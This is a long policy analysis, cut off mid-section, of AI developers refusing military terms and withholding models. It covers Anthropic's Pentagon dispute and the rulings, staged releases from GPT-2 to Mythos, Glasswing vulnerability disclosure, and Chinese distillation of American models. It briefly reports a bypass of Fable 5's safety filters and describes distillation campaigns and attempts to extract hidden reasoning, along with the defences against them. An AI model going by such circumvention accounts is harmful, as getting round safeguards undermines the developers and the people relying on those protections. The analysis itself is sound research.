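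On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent, only the possibility that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a health agency and evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. According to the California record, the health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

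On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Unless the court rehears the case, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and those of its suppliers.

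The two courts disagree about why the government punished Anthropic, and the answer affects what other companies risk by refusing. Judge Lin thought the government objected to the public criticism, in which case a company that declined quietly might have lost only the contract. The appeals court found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If that is right, any company that insists on a similar limit risks the same designation.

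### What the replacements signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of the ban, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a report from 23 February, four days before the deadline, that Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems. Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*): SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection.

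Fewer than eight of these companies offered a substitute for Claude. Several mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Warren notes that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. Still, three developers of leading models had signed within about two months.

Only OpenAI has published part of its contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against automated high-stakes decisions about people. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That clause adds little to existing rules. Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Warren points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons.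 OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's policies even if it later loosens them.

The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from commercial sources. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. The department regularly buys large commercial datasets containing information about Americans, according to Warren, so the amendment appears to forbid a practice the law allows. It does not clearly cover information about Americans that the department collects while looking for something else.

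OpenAI argues that its agreement protects the red lines better than Anthropic's earlier contract did, because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls their safety filters, and its own cleared engineers are involved. This has some force, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. But running in the cloud is a weaker protection than OpenAI suggests. Although it may keep a model out of a drone that has lost its connection, a model in a data centre can still help choose targets. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has to take OpenAI's word for all of this.

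Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI keeps control of its own. Google's contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Turner described the restrictions as aspirational language with no legal force.

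| | Anthropic's terms, which the department rejected | OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Google, late April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Language against mass surveillance, but no veto over lawful decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Forbidden where law or department policy requires human control | Language against use without appropriate human oversight, but no veto |
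| Technical control | None once Anthropic has supplied the model | OpenAI runs the model and its safety filters | Google adjusts its filters on request |

### Did Anthropic's refusal change anything?

Several facts suggest that Anthropic's refusal was futile. One competitor had signed before the refusal, and another signed the day after. All eight companies accepted the department's "lawful use" standard, and the restrictions Anthropic defended no longer cover any new military contract. Competition between the replacements did not raise standards either, since the third large developer to sign accepted looser terms than the second. Officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

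Some of the department's supporters think Anthropic had no right to impose such limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, the lawyer Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the armed forces depend on keeps control over lawful military uses. On that view, Anthropic should have accepted the terms or left. Amodei came close to offering the latter when he proposed to help with a handover.

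The best evidence that the refusal mattered is OpenAI's surveillance clause. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. By 2 March, three days after punishing Anthropic for refusing that standard, the department had accepted wording that limits what it may do with legally purchased data. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the conflict between the department and the AI companies and asked for the same terms for all of them. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. It's hard to imagine OpenAI negotiating and publishing that amendment over a single weekend if Anthropic had signed in January.

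Anthropic's refusal seems to have improved one replacement's terms on one of the two disputed uses without setting a minimum that later suppliers had to meet, and the improvement may not have lasted. Google's contract is weaker, and in July Warren was still asking whether OpenAI's February language remained in force, because the department had given Congress no contract details. Employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still agreed to its deal. Campaigners hoped the dispute would lead Congress to put limits on military AI into the annual defence bill, but in late April Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any.

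No public evidence shows that the department has used any company's model for either use Anthropic refused. According to OpenAI, officials regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the replacements have so far taken over only work that Anthropic was willing to do, such as analysing intelligence, and the dispute was about who decides on future uses. Michael describes the refusal more broadly. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The undisputed facts in the California case mention only the two exclusions.

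Refusing was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. The company told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the government, might not have survived the same treatment.

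### Signing a replacement and switching to it

The department arranged a replacement for Anthropic within hours, but replacing Claude in its systems took much longer. It had built Claude into classified systems over two years. Adevărul cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth's threats to compel Anthropic to supply Claude showed this dependence, since he would have had no reason to make them if other companies could provide an equally good model. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, and the department was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April. It set 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. By 20 November, Michael could say that the department no longer used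 Claude for "war activities".

The switch therefore took at least two months and possibly most of the year. The lawsuits may have caused some of the delay, more than any technical difficulty did, because Lin suspended the bans in a preliminary order on 26 March. But even a customer with willing suppliers had to test new models, get them onto secure networks and rebuild the software around them.

In 2018, Google could leave Project Maven without disrupting operations because the project was young, Google was one of several contractors, and its contract had an end date. The government therefore had little reason to punish it. Anthropic's product was already part of the department's operations, which gave the company more bargaining power than Google had but also gave the department a motive to coerce it. The two administrations also differed in how readily they punished companies, so the department's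 dependence on Anthropic can't explain all of the contrast between the two cases.

The government behaved differently again when it had no close substitute for an Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it to government partners for cyber defence. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it that month, and news reports cited in the California ruling said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", although his department still classed Anthropic as a security risk.

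The department has since tried to keep any supplier from putting it in this position again. It says its agreements with eight companies are meant to prevent "vendor lock", and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on one supplier was a priority. With several models already running on its classified networks, it could drop any one of them faster than it dropped Claude. The next company to refuse would have less bargaining power than Anthropic had, partly because Anthropic's refusal led the department to guard against another.

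## Finished models that were held back, from GPT-2 to Mythos

Google and Anthropic each refused a particular customer, but a developer can also finish a model and keep it from nearly everyone. It is then usually easy to date when another developer built a comparable model, because developers announce their models even when they don't release them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Given the opening of a text, it could write several plausible paragraphs more. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, which had about a twelfth as many parameters as the full model, and withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, led the research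 team that built GPT-2, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the AI companies.

OpenAI released the larger versions in May, on 20 August and finally on 5 November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse, gave some outside researchers early access and worked on software to recognise machine-written text. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.

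Others soon replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had described the method, and repeating it took mainly money for computing and a large collection of web pages. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his version, then decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. They defended the release partly by saying that others could do the same.

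The replacement therefore took six months, and OpenAI's own full release followed eleven weeks later. This supports the claim that others were able to build such a model but fewer were willing to release one. Most of the groups with a copy kept it to themselves, and the software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged releases. This set a norm, but it did not last long or reach everyone. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model outright. Nobody knows whether the six-month delay prevented any harm, since people made little malicious use of such models even after they could download them.

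### Chatbots in 2022

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the public got only a narrow demonstration of LaMDA, which began in August 2022. In December 2022, Pichai and Dean told employees that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

Anthropic also had an unreleased chatbot. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, but the dates are consistent with it.

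OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The underlying model had finished training early that year, and OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months. ChatGPT added a free website where anyone could talk to the model. OpenAI's leaders were themselves acting on the replacement claim. The New York Times later reported that they had hurried partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

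A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. Google's management declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public six weeks later. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. Microsoft reportedly committed another $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023 and added a chatbot to its search engine in February. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its own chatbot in March. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, earned $4.3 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next.

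Anthropic joined in, releasing Claude to approved users in March 2023 and making Claude 2 generally available in July. By then, Vox reported, it had raised $1.45 billion, including about $400 million from Google, and a leaked presentation showed it wanted up to $5 billion more within two years.

Google had been able to release a chatbot for at least eighteen months but became willing to only in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2022, Google's ability to release one was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. The first company to release a product can change the pace of releases even when its rivals already have the means to release their own.

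It is harder to establish how much ChatGPT changed the pace. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022 and the start-up Character.AI in September, but neither drew a comparable response. Google DeepMind's predecessor was considering a limited test of its own chatbot for 2023. Somebody else would probably have had a similar success within a year or so. Even so, a year is a long time in this field, and ChatGPT seems to have brought forward a great deal of investment by months.

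Holding Claude back, on the other hand, did not visibly restrain OpenAI. At most, it postponed the rush from the summer of 2022 to the end of November, and only if an early Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, argued that the delay had a different benefit. It showed that Anthropic was willing to accept a real disadvantage to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. No large developer responded to that signal by waiting.

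### Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose skill at finding software flaws interested the White House. Fortune had revealed its existence in March after a data leak, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wrote in an October reply to a critic, which the blog thezvi reproduces in full, that Anthropic first had a model of this class in February.

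Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company held back Mythos Preview. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model often worked out how to exploit such flaws without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the owners of important software to fix the flaws first.

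Anthropic therefore gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and health care. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction at the time, in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). According to Tech Trenches, however, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

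On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its filters pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters. So the February-to-June delay applied to the model's general abilities. Anthropic never put the model's full hacking ability on general sale, and in October it was still giving security professionals access in tiers, after checking who they were.

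Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way round Fable's filters. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Access had returned by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### How soon others matched Mythos

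The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the best earlier model tested (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank one above the other. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although nobody was defending the network. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general release, which is the important difference between them.

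OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived within three months of February, when Anthropic had Mythos, and within 23 days of the Mythos announcement. OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement in that time, so the two companies must have reached this level largely in parallel. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's explanation is that hacking skill increasingly arises as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working more independently. If so, any lab that improves its models in general will reach this level without aiming to.

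| Model held back | Ready by | Comparable model from someone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | Brown University copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 9 months |
| Mythos-class model (hacking ability) | February 2026 | GPT-5.5, by 30 April 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

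Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, made the replacement sound further off. It predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, but one competitor had already been selling something close to it for at least a month. Ten days later, Anthropic wanted the government's order lifted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do everything shown in the report behind the order. The two statements don't contradict each other, since that report involved only a few minor flaws, but Anthropic chose the emphasis that suited it each time.

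GPT-5.5's safeguards also matter, because a model that refuses to help criminals is a less dangerous replacement. Anthropic said in late May that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-class model. That amounts to a criticism of OpenAI's release, though Anthropic is a competitor.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, took longer. In July AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it was still well short of Mythos. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated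 for the research group Epoch AI that by October its successor, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. That is roughly where closed models stood around the time Mythos was announced, but it doesn't establish whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos.

OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's restriction with GPT-5.5. It faced a similar one with its next model, GPT-5.6, because the US government asked it to limit the release to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have helped persuade officials that such models needed controlling, but no public evidence connects the warnings to the government's request.

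### What defenders did with the time

When a developer releases a hacking model publicly, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers can act faster because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Giving defenders the model a few months early lets them do some of this work before attackers have it. The value of that head start depends on how many fixes reach users before it ends.

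Companies made good use of Mythos Preview in repairing their own software. While testing it, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. It didn't say how many they had fixed in total, and outsiders can't check because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

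Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other programs depend on, and repairs to it came slowly. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a mailing list for security specialists that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By then GPT-5.5 had been available for at least three weeks. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629, or about one in eight, had been patched.

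Software maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 6 July, more than two months after GPT-5.5 went on sale. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave maintainers less than the usual 90 days, except for flaws that Anthropic or its partners had found in the weeks before the announcement.

Even the count of fixes is in dispute. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. It also counts 1,654 duplicates, and says attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck had counted the flaws labelled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger,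 while Anthropic's count of 629 includes any flaw for which the maintainer has released a repair, even without answering the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic by early November. He judged that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Many reports now go unchecked to maintainers who ask to receive them that way, so the maintainers have to check them. The low rate of exploitation could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, as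 VulnCheck suspects, or that maintainers had fixed the useful ones in time.

A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla is one of the quickest to patch, but its users were still exposed between the publication of the fix and the update.

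In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that a run of critical vulnerabilities in late October, which people in the field called "Black October", convinced him that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He thinks the effort to patch the internet had only accelerated behind the scenes. Amodei believes many companies secured their systems before capable models were widely available. Firefox is good evidence for this, but the open-source figures suggest that much more software was still unrepaired when the head start ended.

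### Delaying release and delaying development

None of these developers stopped building new models. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public while it held Mythos back. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, differs from holding back a finished model because it postpones the model itself and whatever comes after it, not just public use.

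A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Researchers from the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, they found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and they attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR did not measure Mythos's contribution separately, but a lab that withholds a model from customers while letting its researchers use it may lose sales without slowing its development of new models.

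When a developer holds a model back, rivals cannot copy its behaviour by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, and they don't lose customers to it. If the developer also stays silent, as Anthropic largely did in 2022, rivals may not learn that such a model is possible. Anthropic announced Mythos with test results and examples, so competitors could still make some progress by aiming for what it had shown. Silence would have slowed them more, but it would have left software companies without a warning.

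Amodei wrote in October that by waiting until June, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its research continued, so it must have mostly lost months in which it could have sold a better model than anyone else's. By the time Fable 5 appeared, customers had been able to buy GPT-5.5 for at least 40 days. This is Amodei's own estimate and he gives no figures, but AISI's results make it plausible, at least for hacking ability.

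### Marketing and computing capacity

Tech Trenches considers the warnings a sales technique and notes how often they came near a product launch or financing event. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. VulnCheck's reviewer wondered whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed the announcements, and AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other. AISI's tests also confirmed that the ability was real. But a truthful warning can still benefit a company, because saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is a memorable way to advertise its abilities.

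Other sceptics think Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone in the spring and presented the limited release as a principled choice. The blog thezvi argues more generally that other considerations forced Anthropic into several of the decisions for which Amodei takes credit, but doesn't say which. Prices are consistent with a shortage. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) once their free credits ran out, compared with $10 for Fable 5 in June and $5 for Opus 4.8. But the high price may also reflect an expensive model or what security teams would pay.

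A shortage of capacity cannot explain why Anthropic kept filtering hacking requests after it had enough to sell Fable 5 to the general public, but it could explain the wait before June. If it does, defenders still had the same months to work in, but Anthropic gave up much less than Amodei suggests, because a company is not abstaining when it lacks the capacity to serve a model to the public.

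## How much Chinese developers depend on the American leaders

OpenAI matched Mythos's hacking ability within about three months, so if Anthropic had dropped out, another American company would have continued almost immediately. If every American lab stopped together, the next developers would be Chinese. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's conclusion that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

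Under the rule, each month of slowdown uses up one month of the lead. That is correct only if Chinese developers would keep their current speed without anyone ahead of them. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published an analysis arguing that they wouldn't. It compares them to a racing cyclist who rides close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes far less effort. Cyclists call this drafting, and in AI the word covers any progress a follower makes by using what the leader has already shown, released or leaked. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone planning a slowdown should therefore ask how large the gap would be if America slowed down, since today's gap reflects the help Chinese developers get from the leaders.

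### What a follower gets from the leader

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best-documented form of drafting. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the volume of high-quality training data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, and a rival's outputs supply such data in bulk. Distillation also spares the follower some of the most expensive work. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American labs now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches until it finds a solution, and training strengthens whatever worked. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the leader's finished solutions. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its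 own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes the limits of distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. A student much smaller than its teacher retains less of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a hard science test, while an R1 student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho also thinks a lab that wants broad reasoning ability still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself.

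Followers copy methods too. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, estimated that DeepSeek's R1 came about two months after o1, the OpenAI model that inspired it. Both models work through a problem step by step before answering. Just knowing that something works also helps rivals decide where to spend their effort. In *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, a source said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT.

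Developers that wait can also buy some training materials for less. Labs buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that a computer can grade, such as repairing a program). According to ChinaTalk, leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and sellers often offer them to more buyers at much lower prices some months later.

Staff who move to China take knowledge with them, but fewer move than the famous examples suggest. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and offer less computing power for experiments. Spies may also steal research secrets or a finished model. ChinaTalk lists this theft as a form of drafting but doesn't estimate how much it contributes.

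Chinese developers also depend on American chips, but a halt at the American labs would not take those chips away. The case for a halt therefore rests on the other kinds of help.

### Distillation campaigns and the effort to stop them

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, collected over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspected exchanges, and it attributed 151 million of those, collected over three months, to Alibaba.

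These counts come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Not every Chinese lab relies on distillation. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Its founder reportedly argued that copying Claude would help ByteDance close the gap but make it hard to move ahead.

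The volume of distillation is large enough to matter. Ho calculates that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. When a new version of Claude was released, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day, which suggests that older models did not serve it as well.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It reports that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and it might lose 5–7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI hired testers to try to recover the hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Google joined the two companies in sharing information about distillers through an industry body, according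 to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fudan University.

Some of the supply is hard to cut off. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these sales much harder to stop than direct attacks. Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When Claude writes software, the customer sees the code and each action Claude took, and a follower can run the code to check whether it works. Most of MiniMax's exchanges concerned this kind of programming.

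The crackdown on distillation has produced some early evidence of how much Chinese labs depend on it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain much of a delay that people were already describing a week later. Still, the evidence is one anonymous source's account of one late model, and AI labs miss deadlines for many reasons.

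### The lag now, and the lag without help

Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into a single capability index and compares the release dates of models with similar scores. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Release dates probably understate the gap, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to the gap to account for this.

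In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, reached its level of capability 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 did. By this measure, the lag is only about half of Epoch AI's figure, for several reasons.

- Epoch AI's figure is an average over three years, and the lag shrank in early 2026. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had averaged only four months behind closed ones since January.
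- The lower figure rests on a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, yaroslavvb found, the open-weight lag had fallen from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half.
- The choice of tests matters a great deal. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

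A lag in months measures the time since a closed model first reached the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. On Artificial Analysis's index, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the leaders gained most of those 18 points in a few months, a follower with less computing power may need longer.

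The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated how far Chinese labs would lag without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasoned that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relationship is steady, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead.

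The Institute used DeepSeek's distillation experiments and what little other evidence exists to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the arithmetic because four times as many is two doublings. ChinaTalk adds the distillation estimate to the observed lag, plus a little for other forms of drafting, and concludes that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans.

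By the Institute's estimate, distillation accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and the observed lag. That leaves nothing to attribute to copied methods, cheap data or Chinese engineering skill, although all of them surely help. If the true lag is nine months because of unreleased American models, distillation and these other causes together account for only four months. Either the Institute overestimates the effect of distillation or the lead from computing power alone should be longer than 13 months.

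### A six-month American halt

Suppose every American lab stops improving its models for six months but keeps selling its existing ones. Suppose also that the Chinese labs start seven months behind, measured at the usual pace of progress.

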